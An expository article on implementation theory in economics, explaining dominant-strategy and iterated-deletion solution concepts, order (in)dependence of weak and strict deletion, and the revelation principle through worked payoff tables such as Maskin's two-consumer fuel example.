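# Implementation Theory with Dominance: Dominant Strategies, Iterated Deletion and Exact Implementation

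## Stating the target and the assumption about players

Implementation theory, a branch of game theory and economics, studies which outcomes a designer can secure by choosing the rules of a game, or by attaching payments to one, when the players pursue their own ends and know things the designer does not. For example, a government deciding whether to build a road does not know what the road is worth to each citizen, and a seller who wants the goods in an auction to go to the bidder who values them most does not know how much each bidder values them. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) described the field as the engineering side of economic theory. Economic theorists often start with an institution and try to predict its results, while a designer starts with a result and looks for an institution that would produce it.

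The field grew out of a debate in the 1930s about whether central planning could do as well as markets. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that it could, and Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed, but neither side precisely defined terms such as "decentralization". Leonid Hurwicz formally defined such terms in papers of 1960 and 1972. He also introduced incentive compatibility in those papers, the requirement that rules give people with private information a reason to act on it as the designer hopes.

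Any claim that a design works depends on a target and an assumption about how players choose. Assumptions based on dominance are among the most modest available. Roughly, the idea is that players avoid a strategy when another would serve them at least as well whatever the other players do.

### Games, mechanisms and types

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy profile lists one strategy for every player, and a payoff function gives each player a number for each profile. Higher numbers are better for that player.

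A mechanism consists of a set of messages or strategies for each player and a rule g that assigns an outcome, such as a winner and a price, to every combination of the players' choices. It contains no payoffs, because the designer does not know the players' preferences over outcomes. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, therefore call it a "game form" and reserve "game" for a game form combined with the players' preferences. The same mechanism produces a different game for each set of preferences the players might have.

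Maskin gives an example with two energy consumers, Alice and Bob, and an authority that must choose one fuel for both. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety, and their rankings of the fuels depend on whether they are patient (put a lot of weight on the future) or impatient (put little weight on it).

| Rank | Alice, impatient | Alice, patient | Bob, impatient | Bob, patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
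| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| 2 | oil | gas | oil | gas |
| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | oil | gas | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both consumers, Alice and Bob, rank first or second. In the lecture, they are either both impatient, in which case the right choice is oil, or both patient, in which case it is gas. Alice and Bob know which case holds, but the authority does not.

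Asking Alice and Bob which case holds, and tossing a coin between oil and gas if their answers differ, does not work. Alice prefers gas to oil in both cases, so she always reports "patient". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always reports "impatient", and the authority tosses the coin every time. The lecture then offers a mechanism in which Alice picks a row and Bob simultaneously picks a column, and neither is asked any questions.

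| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

If Alice and Bob are both impatient, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice's best answer to Left is Top, and the result is oil. If both are patient, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, Bob's best answer to Bottom is Right, and the result is gas. The authority gets the right fuel in both cases and does not need to know whether the players are patient.

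A player's type is their private information. In the work on dominance, the type mostly fixes that player's own preferences, and each player needs to know only their own. A type profile, written θ, lists one type for each player. The designer must also decide which profiles are possible, because the mechanism has to work at all of them. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, point out that the task gets easier as the set of possible profiles shrinks. Suppose we go beyond the lecture and allow Alice to be impatient while Bob is patient, and the reverse. The mechanism must then handle four profiles instead of two.

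### Functions and correspondences

The designer's target is either a social choice function, which assigns a single outcome to each type profile, or a social choice correspondence, usually written F, which assigns a set F(θ) of acceptable outcomes to each type profile θ. Writers often use "social choice rule" to cover both.

The enlarged energy example shows how a correspondence arises. When Alice is patient and Bob impatient, only nuclear power is in the top two for both. When Alice is impatient and Bob patient, gas and oil both qualify, and the authority's criterion does not rank one above the other. The authority can pick one arbitrarily, which turns the target back into a function, or accept both. A more familiar correspondence is the Pareto rule, which accepts every outcome for which no alternative would make one person better off without making another worse off.

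The choice between the two affects what the designer can achieve. A correspondence gives the designer more room, since the players' behaviour may lead to any of several acceptable results, but less control over which one occurs.

### Solution concepts

A designer who has written the rules still needs to predict what people will do under them. A solution concept is a general way to make that prediction. For any mechanism G and type profile θ, it gives the set E(G, θ) of strategy profiles that players may be expected to use. *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation* (Carroll, 2014) describes a solution concept as the set of assumptions the designer is willing to make about behaviour. Applying the rule g to the strategy profiles in E(G, θ) gives g(E(G, θ)), the set of outcomes the designer should be prepared for. A mechanism implements F if this set matches F(θ) at every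 possible θ.

The definitions of dominance are easiest to understand from a table. Row chooses among Up, Middle and Down. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

One strategy strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other players do. Up strictly dominates Down, since it yields 2 rather than 1 against Left and 1 rather than 0 against Right. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. Up weakly dominates Middle because the two tie against Left and Up does better against Right. Because of the tie, no strategy strictly dominates Middle.

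A strategy is undominated if no other strategy of the same player dominates it, so which strategies are undominated depends on the kind of dominance used. In the table, Row has one weakly undominated strategy, Up, and two strictly undominated ones, Up and Middle.

A player's dominant strategy is at least as good as each of their other strategies, whatever the other players do. Up is dominant for Row and Left for Column. Dasgupta and colleagues allow ties, so a player can have two dominant strategies. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, require a dominant strategy to weakly dominate each of the others, which allows at most one. They note that classical mechanism design does not impose this extra condition.

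In many games, players have no dominant strategy. In the energy mechanism, impatient Alice prefers Top if Bob plays Left and Bottom if he plays Right, so both strategies are undominated and neither is dominant. Because payoffs in a mechanism depend on a player's type, so does dominance. For patient Alice, Bottom strictly dominates Top.

### What each assumption asks of the players

Ruling out strictly dominated strategies requires little of players. Row need only know their own payoffs and prefer more to less, because no belief about Column could make Down a good choice. Ruling out weakly dominated strategies also requires some caution. A Row player who is certain that Column will choose Left loses nothing by choosing Middle, so the prediction that Row will avoid Middle assumes that Row does not treat Right as impossible. That assumption is often reasonable, but it is harder to justify in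 this table, because Left is strictly better for Column and Row can see that. If one deletes Right first, Middle always gives Row the same payoff as Up and is no longer dominated, so the order of deletion can matter.

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of the others. Using it to predict play assumes that each player correctly anticipates what the others will do. Maskin and Sjostrom observe that formal justifications usually also suppose that every player knows the full state of the world, including the others' preferences. If a game has several equilibria, the players must settle on the same one. Nash equilibrium also allows weakly dominated strategies. In the table above, Middle with Left is an equilibrium, since Row cannot gain by moving to Up.

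A player with a dominant strategy, by contrast, does not need to form beliefs about anyone else. Carroll calls dominant-strategy implementation about as robust as one could wish for, and contrasts it with the Bayesian approach, in which the designer assumes a specific probability distribution over types and typically assumes that the players share it. Implementation in undominated strategies keeps most of that robustness. Sen (2021), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies via Bounded Mechanisms*, notes that under both concepts the strategies open to a player depend only on that player's own type, and that neither concept uses beliefs. But a player may have many undominated strategies, so the designer has to accept a set of predictions.

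Monderer and Tennenholtz go further and hold that using an undominated strategy is rational under any reasonable definition of rationality. But they mean weak dominance, and the Row player who is sure of Left loses nothing by making a weakly dominated choice. The claim that a rational player never chooses a dominated strategy holds without qualification only for strict dominance.

Assuming less about how players behave leaves a larger set of outcomes to control. The energy mechanism shows how much larger. Every dominance in it is strict, so weak and strict dominance give the same results. The Nash column excludes randomised play.

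| Alice | Bob | Target | Nash equilibrium | Undominated strategies | Repeated deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| impatient | impatient | oil | oil | oil, nuclear | oil |
| patient | patient | gas | gas | nuclear, gas | gas |
| patient | impatient | nuclear | nuclear | nuclear | nuclear |
| impatient | patient | oil, gas | oil, gas | all four fuels | all four fuels |

Under Nash equilibrium, the mechanism succeeds at every profile, including the two that the lecture does not consider. Under undominated strategies, it succeeds only at the third profile. With repeated deletion, it also succeeds at the first two. In the first, Alice can count on Bob to avoid Right, which Left dominates, and in the second, Bob can count on Alice to avoid Top, which Bottom dominates. The mechanism still fails at the last profile, where neither player has a dominated strategy to delete and both coal and nuclear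 power remain possible.

Maskin and Sjostrom insist that the solution concept should suit the mechanism and the people in it, so a designer cannot simply choose the one with the best results. They admit that this requirement is hard to state mathematically. They cite experiments in which behaviour changed with features that theory treats as irrelevant, such as the labels on strategies. They also suggest that the design may include explaining the mechanism to the players, even telling them that a given strategy is dominated.

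### Partial, weak and full implementation

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) uses a single notation to set out three possible meanings of "this mechanism implements the target". Each is a condition that must hold at every type profile θ.

| Claim | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Partial implementation | some m in E(G, θ) has g(m) in F(θ) | some predicted play gives an acceptable outcome |
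| Weak implementation | g(E(G, θ)) is non-empty and lies inside F(θ) | all predicted play gives acceptable outcomes |
| Full implementation | g(E(G, θ)) = F(θ) | the predicted outcomes are exactly the target set |

The "non-empty" clause rules out mechanisms that would qualify only because the solution concept predicts no outcome in them. Full implementation implies weak implementation, which implies partial implementation. The energy mechanism fully implements the authority's correspondence in Nash equilibrium but only partially implements it in undominated strategies. In undominated strategies the right fuel is always a possible result, but in three of the four rows another fuel is possible too. A variant that delivered only gas in the bottom row and matched the target elsewhere would implement it weakly but not fully.

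Truthful implementation is the best-known form of partial implementation. It uses a direct mechanism, in which each player reports a type, and requires that honest reporting be among the predicted strategy profiles and lead to an acceptable outcome. If honesty is a dominant strategy for every type, the rule is strategy-proof. Under either property, other predicted play can still lead to bad results. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a direct mechanism for two players, each with two possible preference orderings, in which honesty is always dominant. At one preference profile, the false report is also dominant for both players, because each is indifferent between the outcomes of the false and honest reports. If both make the false report, the result lies outside the target set, and another outcome is better for at least one player and worse for neither.

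Dasgupta and colleagues do not find the example very disturbing, since people who lose nothing by honesty may well be honest. They also show that it depends on indifference. If no player is ever indifferent between two distinct outcomes, all profiles of dominant strategies give the same outcome. Given two such profiles, replacing the first player's strategy in one with that player's strategy in the other leaves the player exactly as well off, because both strategies are dominant, so the outcome cannot change. Doing the same for each player in turn converts one profile into the other without changing the outcome. Truthful and weak implementation therefore coincide, and only a social choice function can be fully implemented.

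No such collapse occurs for undominated strategies, because a player may have several that lead to different outcomes. The distinction between partial and weak implementation therefore matters most under the weaker dominance assumptions.

A mechanism can also reach the target while everybody lies. Suppose there are two voters and two options, a and b, where b should be chosen only if both voters prefer it, and the mechanism reverses every reported preference before applying this rule. Each voter's dominant strategy is then to report the opposite of the truth, and the outcome is always right. *Reasoning about Social Choice Functions* (2011) uses examples with two voters and two options to show that implementation and truthful implementation are independent, meaning that a mechanism can achieve either without the other.

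Authors use these names differently. Dasgupta and colleagues use "implement" for the weak claim and add "fully" for the equality. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026), which deals with dominant strategies, uses the unqualified word for the equality, and Kartik, Tercieux and Holden likewise reserve it for full implementation. *Complexity of Strong Implementability* (2009) calls implementation "weak" when some equilibrium gives the target, which is partial implementation, and "strong" when every equilibrium does. Carroll uses "weak" as in the table, and "strong" when, in addition, some undominated play reaches each acceptable outcome. None of these uses of "weak" refers to weak dominance. It is safest to check whether the formula contains "some", "inside" or "equals".

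Researchers disagree about whether a designer should want full implementation or settle for weak. Carroll argues for weak implementation because a designer who claims to know only that players avoid dominated strategies cannot steer them towards a particular acceptable outcome, so knowing that each one could occur is of little use. Full implementation does require that each acceptable outcome can occur, and some definitions state this requirement separately. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025), which lets players coordinate on shared signals, has one condition requiring that a Nash equilibrium exist for each target outcome and another requiring that no correlated equilibrium lead outside the target. Full and weak implementation are formally close, since, as Maskin and Sjostrom note, weakly implementing a correspondence amounts to fully implementing some smaller correspondence inside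 it.

A finite mechanism that weakly implements a target when players avoid only strictly dominated strategies still does so when they also avoid weakly dominated ones, because a strategy that is not weakly dominated is not strictly dominated either. Full implementation may not carry over, because the smaller set of predictions may lose one of the target outcomes.

### Designers who can only pay

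So far the designer has written the rules. Monderer and Tennenholtz study an interested party with much less power, such as a network manager who cannot change the communication protocol or a broker who cannot change how an agency sells its goods. The game already has its strategies and payoffs, and the interested party cannot add or forbid strategies or fine anyone. It can only promise non-negative payments that depend on what the players do, so it must observe their choices, and they must believe it will pay.

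The target is now a set O of strategy profiles in the given game. The basic version has no types, since the party knows the payoffs. The promises implement O if the game with payments added has at least one profile of weakly undominated strategies and every such profile belongs to O. This is weak implementation with strategy profiles in place of outcomes. Large enough promises can always implement O, so the interesting question is the cost. A k-implementation pays at most k in total at any undominated profile.

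The word "exact" means something different in each of these settings. Exact implementation of a strategy set O means that the undominated strategy profiles are all of O and nothing else. Ordinary implementation requires only that they lie in O. Exact implementation of a social choice function means that players reach the target outcome itself, whereas virtual implementation delivers it only with probability as close to one as the designer likes. *Pareto Efficient Nash Implementation Via Approval Voting* (2015) uses "exactly" in this second sense, for a voting mechanism whose outcomes are within a small margin ε of Pareto efficiency.

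## Checking which strategies may be deleted, and in what order

In the energy example, the mechanism reached its target at one of the four type profiles when players only avoided dominated strategies, and at three when they deleted dominated strategies repeatedly. But there are several procedures for repeated deletion, and they can leave different strategies in the same game, so a designer has to choose a procedure before using it to test a mechanism.

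### Four procedures

The simplest procedure is a single round of deletion. The designer compares each strategy with the same player's other strategies in the original game and deletes all the dominated ones at once.

In iterated strict deletion, the designer removes all strictly dominated strategies, then repeats this on the smaller game until none remain. A strategy that survives one round can become dominated in the next if it was worth keeping only against opponents' strategies that have since been deleted. Iterated weak deletion works the same way with weak dominance. Economists call weakly undominated strategies "admissible", so Catonini and De Vito (2023), in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, call this procedure "iterated admissibility". Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, defended a hybrid in which the first round removes all weakly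 dominated strategies and later rounds remove only strictly dominated ones.

The following game separates the four procedures. Row's payoff comes first.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **c** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

| Procedure | Row keeps | Column keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated strict deletion | a, b, c | x, y, z |
| One weak round | a, b | x, y, z |
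| One weak round, then strict rounds | a, b | x, y |
| Iterated weak deletion | a | x |

Strict dominance deletes nothing, because Row gets 1 against y from every strategy and each of Column's strategies is the best reply to one of Row's. But b weakly dominates c, because the two tie against x and y and b gives Row more against z. Once c is deleted, x and y both strictly dominate z, so the hybrid procedure deletes z and stops. Iterated weak deletion goes on to delete b, because without z, a ties with b against y and beats it against x. Column then prefers x to y.

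A strategy can also be dominated by a mixed strategy, which gives a probability to each ordinary, or pure, strategy and whose payoff is the average of their payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose Row has three strategies, with payoffs of 3 and 0, 1 and 1, and 0 and 3 against Column's two strategies. Choosing between the first and third by a coin toss gives an average payoff of 1.5 whatever Column does, so this mixture strictly dominates the second strategy, although neither the first nor the third does so alone.

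When mixtures count as dominators, dominance can be described in terms of beliefs. Hillas and Samet (2014) note in *Weak Dominance* that some mixture strictly dominates a strategy exactly when the strategy is not a best response to any belief about the opponents' joint play. Catonini and De Vito cite a parallel result for weak dominance, that a strategy is weakly undominated exactly when it is a best response to some belief that gives every combination of opposing strategies a positive probability. Both results assume that averaging payoffs is meaningful. A designer who knows only how players rank outcomes should count only pure dominators, and may then have to plan for a larger set of predictions.

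### Why the order does not matter for strict dominance

A designer who deletes strictly dominated strategies in a finite game may remove them one at a time, all at once, or one player at a time, and will always end with the same game. Apt (2010) gives a short proof in *Direct Proofs of Order Independence*.

Suppose a round of deletion leaves a strictly dominated strategy s in the game. Since the game is finite, some undominated strategy t dominates s. The round cannot have deleted t, and t does better than s against everything the opponents could play before the round, so it also does better against everything they can still play. Hence s remains dominated. Apt calls a kind of dominance hereditary if dominated strategies that survive a round always remain dominated.

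If two people start from the same game and delete different dominated strategies, any dominated strategies they spared are still dominated and can be deleted in the next round. Both then reach the game that deleting every dominated strategy at once would have produced. Different deletions from the same game can therefore always lead to a common game, and a finite game eventually runs out of strategies to delete. A result Max Newman published in 1942 guarantees that a step-by-step procedure with these two properties has a single end point.

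The argument also works for mixed dominators, with one extra step. If a round deletes a strategy used in a mixture that dominates s, replacing that strategy with whatever dominated it gives a new mixture that still dominates s.

### What goes wrong in infinite games

Suppose a single player names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that number as a payoff. Every choice is strictly dominated, because a higher number is always available. If the designer deletes the numbers above 1/2 and then those below it, 1/2 survives because no higher number remains. Any other number could survive in the same way, and if the designer deletes every dominated number at once, none survives.

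Crescenzi (2025), in *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games*, uses this game to compare two rules. The nested rule deletes a strategy only if a remaining strategy dominates it, while the universal rule also counts dominance by strategies deleted earlier. The universal rule correctly empties the one-player game in every order, because the player has no best choice. Chen, Long and Luo (2007), in *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games*, proved that in every game the universal rule gives the same result whatever the order of deletion, although some games need uncountably many rounds. They describe a survivor such as 1/2 as a spurious Nash equilibrium because it is an equilibrium of the reduced game but not of the original.

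The nested rule, which is simpler and used in many textbooks, is safe if strategy sets are compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded) and each player's payoff is upper semicontinuous in that player's own strategy. Upper semicontinuity means that the payoff never drops suddenly at a limit. Dufwenberg and Stegeman (2002) showed in *Existence and Uniqueness of Maximal Reductions Under Iterated Strict Dominance* that the order of deletion does not matter under these conditions. The open interval is not compact, so it does not meet them.

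Crescenzi showed that the nested and universal rules give the same result exactly when every game in which a nested deletion can end is bounded. A game is bounded if, whenever some strategy, deleted or not, dominates a remaining one, an undominated strategy also dominates it. Crescenzi adapted this condition from the bounded mechanisms that Matthew Jackson introduced into implementation theory in 1992. Checking that the nested rule is order-independent is not enough. In a game Crescenzi constructs, every nested order gives the same result, but that result still contains strategies the universal rule would delete. According to *Pathologies of iterated strict dominance revisited* (2025), a modified procedure with bounded dominance relations mitigates the problem of spurious equilibria but has no effect on order dependence.

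### How the order changes weak deletion

Weak dominance is order-dependent even in very small finite games.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If Row deletes T first, Column faces only M and B. R gives Column 1 against either, while L gives Column 1 against M and 0 against B, so R weakly dominates L. Once L is deleted, M and B both give Row 2 and Column 1, and no further deletion is possible.

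If Row deletes B first, Column faces T and M. L gives Column a payoff of 1 against both, while R gives 0 against T, so L weakly dominates R. Column deletes R, and each player's payoff is 1. If Row deletes T and B together, Column faces only M and is indifferent between L and R, so both (M, L) and (M, R) remain possible.

Heredity fails here because weak dominance requires the dominating strategy to do strictly better in at least one case, and deletion can remove that case. L beats R only against T, and R beats L only against B, so deleting T removes Column's only reason to keep L, and deleting B does the same for R. Strict dominance does not depend on any single case.

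Koriyama and Núñez (2013), in *Hybrid Procedures*, call iterated weak deletion controversial and list its dependence on order among its least attractive features. They note that deleting a weakly dominated strategy from a finite game cannot create a new Nash equilibrium. It can remove existing ones, though. In the example, T with L and B with R are both equilibria, and each order of deletion removes one of them.

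One response is to require that every round delete all weakly dominated strategies of all players. Apt (2004), in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, regards this maximal deletion as a natural choice when the order matters. It gives every finite game a unique result, but only by fixing the order by convention, and players who delete strategies in a different order may still reach a different result.

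### When weak deletion does not depend on the order

In the example, Column is indifferent between L and R when Row plays M, but Row's payoff is 1 in one case and 2 in the other. *Order independence for iterated weak dominance* (Marx and Swinkels, 1997) showed that order dependence comes from ties like this. Its condition, transference of decision-maker indifference (TDI), requires that whenever a player is indifferent between two strategies, given what the others do, everyone else is indifferent too. Under TDI, every order of weak deletion by pure strategies gives the same game, apart from the names of strategies and duplicates that give all players identical payoffs. For deletion by mixed strategies, Koriyama and Núñez use a stronger version of the condition, which TDI implies in all but exceptional cases.

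Marx and Swinkels also have a result for games that violate TDI. One strategy nicely weakly dominates another if it weakly dominates it and, whenever the player choosing between them gets the same payoff from both, so does every other player. Nice deletion gives the same result in every order, up to the same duplicates. In the example, M nicely dominates T and B, but neither L nor R ever nicely dominates the other, so every order ends with M against both L and R. The remaining payoffs, 1 and 1 or 2 and 1, include the results of all the ordinary orders. Marx and Swinkels proved that this holds generally, so nice deletion gives an upper bound on what any order of weak deletion can leave.

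Mechanisms can easily violate TDI. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A losing bidder who raises a bid without winning may change the price the winner pays while their own payoff stays the same. A designer who uses iterated weak deletion in such a mechanism cannot assume order independence.

The condition holds more readily in extensive games, in which players move in sequence along a tree. In a generic extensive game, no player receives the same payoff at two different end points. So if a player is indifferent between two strategies, both must lead to the same end point, and the other players are indifferent too. Marx and Swinkels state in the working-paper version of *Order Independence for Iterated Weak Dominance* that their condition covers the strategy table of every generic extensive game.

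For extensive games with ties, Chen and Micali (2013), in *The order independence of iterated dominance in extensive games*, replace weak dominance with a stricter notion. One strategy distinguishably dominates another if the two lead to different end points against some opposing strategies and the first gives a strictly higher payoff in every such case. If two strategies reach different end points with equal payoffs against some opposing strategy, neither distinguishably dominates the other, even if one is better elsewhere and weak dominance would delete the worse one.

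Chen and Micali prove that in finite games whose players never forget their own moves or what they knew, different orders of distinguishable deletion can leave very different strategies but always the same set of end points. That is usually enough for a designer, since the target concerns outcomes. But the players' choices may be less predictable than under weak deletion. When weak dominance coincides with its nice version, as under the mixed-strategy form of TDI, weak deletion leaves only payoffs that distinguishable deletion also leaves, and sometimes fewer of them.

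In a finite game where every player sees all earlier moves and no player has equal payoffs at two end points, one can imitate backward induction, which solves a game from its last moves to its first, by deleting weakly dominated strategies in a matching order. *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (Apt and Simon, 2023) extends this result to infinite trees in which every line of play ends, provided that backward-looking equilibria exist and are payoff-equivalent in every part of the tree. The theorem establishes that one suitable order solves the game, so a designer who cites it still has to explain why players would follow that order, or show separately that other orders give the same outcome.

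### What players must know or believe

The usual justification for iterated strict deletion is common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all players are rational, all know this, all know that all know it, and so on. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* credits the result to 1984 papers by Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce. A rational player avoids strictly dominated strategies. A rational player who knows that the others are rational can ignore their strictly dominated strategies, and then avoids any strategy that is strictly dominated in the remaining game. Each further round requires another level of this knowledge, and people in experiments often stop after a few rounds.

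Hillas and Samet examine a possible gap in this argument. By the end, players know that their opponents will use only surviving strategies, but the early deletions rest on the assumption that they know much less. The gap is harmless for strict dominance. A strategy that does worse than another against every opposing strategy in a set also does worse against every opposing strategy in any subset, so the early deletions remain justified as players learn more.

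One round of deleting weakly dominated strategies requires only that players be cautious, meaning that each gives every combination of opposing strategies some positive probability. A second round is harder to justify, because a player who has deleted opposing strategies seems to have ruled them out, which conflicts with the caution that justified the first round.

Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, showed that common knowledge that players avoid weakly dominated strategies is not equivalent to iterated weak deletion. In some games, this knowledge does not even determine which strategies to delete. A game adapted from Hillas and Samet shows why.

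| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **M** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 4, 2 |

In this game, C weakly dominates R. Once R is deleted, T and M both weakly dominate B, and once B is deleted, L weakly dominates C. This leaves L for Column and T or M for Row. But if Row knows that Column will play L, then B gives Row a payoff of 1, as T and M do, and nothing dominates it. B was a poor choice only while Column might play C, and the last step deleted C. This problem is separate from order dependence, because only one order of weak deletion is possible here.

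Hillas and Samet's remedy is to delete profiles, which are combinations of strategies, instead of whole strategies. They call a profile a flaw if it contains a weakly dominated strategy and the dominating strategy would have given that player a strictly higher payoff against the same opposing strategies. Column might reasonably play R if certain that Row will not play B, so only B with R is deleted at first. Row can then play B only if sure that Column will not play C, so B with C is deleted next. Finally, M with C and M with R are deleted, because L would have given Column a higher payoff against M. Five profiles remain: T with any of Column's strategies, and L with M or B.

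Iterated weak deletion would have left only two of these. Flaw deletion gives the same result in every order. When it is common knowledge that players avoid strategies that are weakly dominated given what they know, they can play only profiles that survive flaw deletion.

Catonini and De Vito defend iterated weak deletion by redefining belief. Their players rank their conjectures and use a lower one only when the higher ones leave a tie. In the game above, Row might expect L, and rank C second and R last. T, M and B tie against L, and C then rules out B. So Row can be practically certain of L and still have a reason to avoid B. If Row had ranked R ahead of C, B would have been the best choice. The defence therefore requires players to rank even the choices they do not expect by how well those choices fit with cautious reasoning, and to believe that others do the same.

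Catonini and De Vito show that whether players follow iterated weak deletion also depends on which beliefs they consider possible. In one of their examples, Ann can end the game at once with 2 for each player, or go on to a stage where she and Bob choose simultaneously between two options. Matching on one option gives Ann 3 and Bob 1, matching on the other gives Ann 1 and Bob 3, and failing to match gives both nothing. Iterated weak deletion predicts that Ann goes on and gets 3. She would never go on in order to get 1, so Bob should infer that she is aiming for 3. But if everyone believes, by convention, that Bob insists on his favourite option, Ann ends the game at once. Cautious players with such restricted beliefs can satisfy all of Catonini and De Vito's conditions and still play this way.

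Dekel and Fudenberg's objection starts from doubts about payoffs. In the game with strategies a, b and c, suppose Row thinks Column will almost certainly choose y, but sees a tiny chance that Column has different payoffs, does not care about the result and picks at random. Against y, a and b both give Row 1. Against a Column who picks at random, a gives 1 on average and b gives 5/3. So b is the better choice, however small the chance, and removing it by iterated weak deletion was a mistake. Deleting z is still justified under the same doubt, because Column does strictly better by avoiding z when Row plays a or b, and a small chance that Row plays c does not outweigh that.

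Dekel and Fudenberg prove that this holds in general. If one applies iterated weak deletion to games with ever smaller doubts of this kind, the profiles that can survive in the limit are exactly those left by one round of weak deletion followed by rounds of strict deletion. Schulte's *Iterated Backward Inference* (2003) derives the same procedure for two-player strategy tables with no doubts about payoffs, by assuming that players are cautious and respect one another's commonly known preferences. The hybrid thus has a firmer basis than iterated weak deletion when players know the game well. Mechanisms often involve private information, however, and Frick and Romm's *Rational behavior under correlated uncertainty* argues that the justification is then very sensitive to how one models the small uncertainty.

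### What a designer must state

A claim that a mechanism works "by iterated dominance" cannot be checked until the designer says which kind of dominance applies in each round, whether mixtures count as dominators, and when deletion stops. In a finite game with mixed dominators, whatever survives maximal weak deletion also survives the hybrid procedure, and whatever survives the hybrid survives both iterated strict deletion and a single weak round. A proof of weak implementation under iterated strict deletion or a single weak round therefore covers the hybrid procedure, and a proof under any of these three covers maximal weak deletion. A proof under iterated strict deletion does not cover a single weak round, or the reverse, because iterated strict deletion keeps c in the game with strategies a, b and c, while a single weak round may keep strategies that become strictly dominated only after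 others are deleted. A proof under maximal weak deletion covers none of the other procedures. Full implementation need not carry over in either direction.

For weak deletion, the designer must also specify the order or show that it does not matter. Suppose the target in the game with T, M and B is the payoff pair (2, 1). The claim that the game implements this target is true if Row deletes T first and false if Row deletes B first, and maximal deletion supports only partial implementation. TDI would remove the ambiguity, and some mechanisms use fines to make every order lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, the designer can run nice deletion once. If only acceptable outcomes produce the payoffs that remain, the claim holds for every order of weak deletion. In the hybrid procedure, the weak round must remove all weakly dominated strategies together, since removing only T would leave B in place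 permanently.

From the second round on, the result depends on what players know about one another's types. When Alice and Bob are both impatient, the energy mechanism is certain to produce oil only if Alice knows Bob's type. If she thought he might be patient, she could not delete Right, which is a patient Bob's best reply to Bottom. She might then play Bottom, and the result could be nuclear power. So a designer who uses more than one round has to state who knows whose payoffs, as well as the set of possible type profiles.

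If players can choose from infinitely many messages, the designer must also specify whether a deleted strategy can still be used to justify deleting others, or prove that the mechanism stays bounded as deletion proceeds. Otherwise, the predicted choice in a proof could be a message like 1/2 in the number game, which every player would want to abandon.

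## Testing whether the target can be reached in dominant strategies

Dominant strategies avoid two difficulties of iterated deletion, because there are no rounds to order and players don't need to know each other's payoffs. Mechanisms can use any messages, so trying them one at a time can never show that a target is out of reach. The revelation principle lets the designer determine whether any mechanism reaches the target in dominant strategies without searching through them all.

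### The revelation principle

Suppose a mechanism g implements a correspondence F in dominant strategies. For each type θ_i of each player i, let s_i(θ_i) be one of the dominant strategies of that type. Let h be the direct mechanism in which the designer plays the chosen strategy for each reported type, so that h(θ) = g(s(θ)). By the revelation principle, honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every type in h, and honest reports always lead to an outcome in F.

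Dasgupta and colleagues prove this as follows. Suppose player i has type θ_i. If the player reports it honestly, the designer plays s_i(θ_i) in g for them, and if they report a false type θ_i′, the designer plays s_i(θ_i′). Whatever strategies the designer plays for the others, s_i(θ_i) is at least as good for player i as s_i(θ_i′), so honesty is at least as good as lying. If everyone is honest, the outcome is g(s(θ)), which lies in F(θ) because g implements F.

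The construction discards every strategy in g that nobody picked. Sen explains that this is safe because a dominant strategy stays dominant when some of the other players' strategies are removed. The principle fails for undominated strategies, because removing other players' strategies can make an undominated strategy dominated or a dominated one undominated.

For a social choice function f, the test is whether f is strategy-proof. The designer checks that no player ever gains by reporting a false type, whatever the player's true type and whatever the others report. For a correspondence F, the designer needs at least one strategy-proof function that always selects from F.

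The energy example fails this test. When Alice is impatient and Bob is patient, the authority has to choose between oil and gas. If it chooses oil, Alice, who prefers gas, can report "patient", which leaves gas as the only acceptable fuel. If it chooses gas, Bob, who prefers oil, can report "impatient", which leaves only oil. No function that selects from the acceptable fuels is strategy-proof, so no mechanism implements the authority's correspondence in dominant strategies. The two-by-two mechanism does implement it in Nash equilibrium.

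Dasgupta and colleagues give an equivalent condition that often reveals a violation faster. Suppose f selects a, and then one player's type changes. If the player liked a at least as much as b before the change and strictly prefers a to b after it, f must not switch from a to b. Bob prefers oil to gas whether he is patient or not, so f must not switch from oil to gas when only his type changes.

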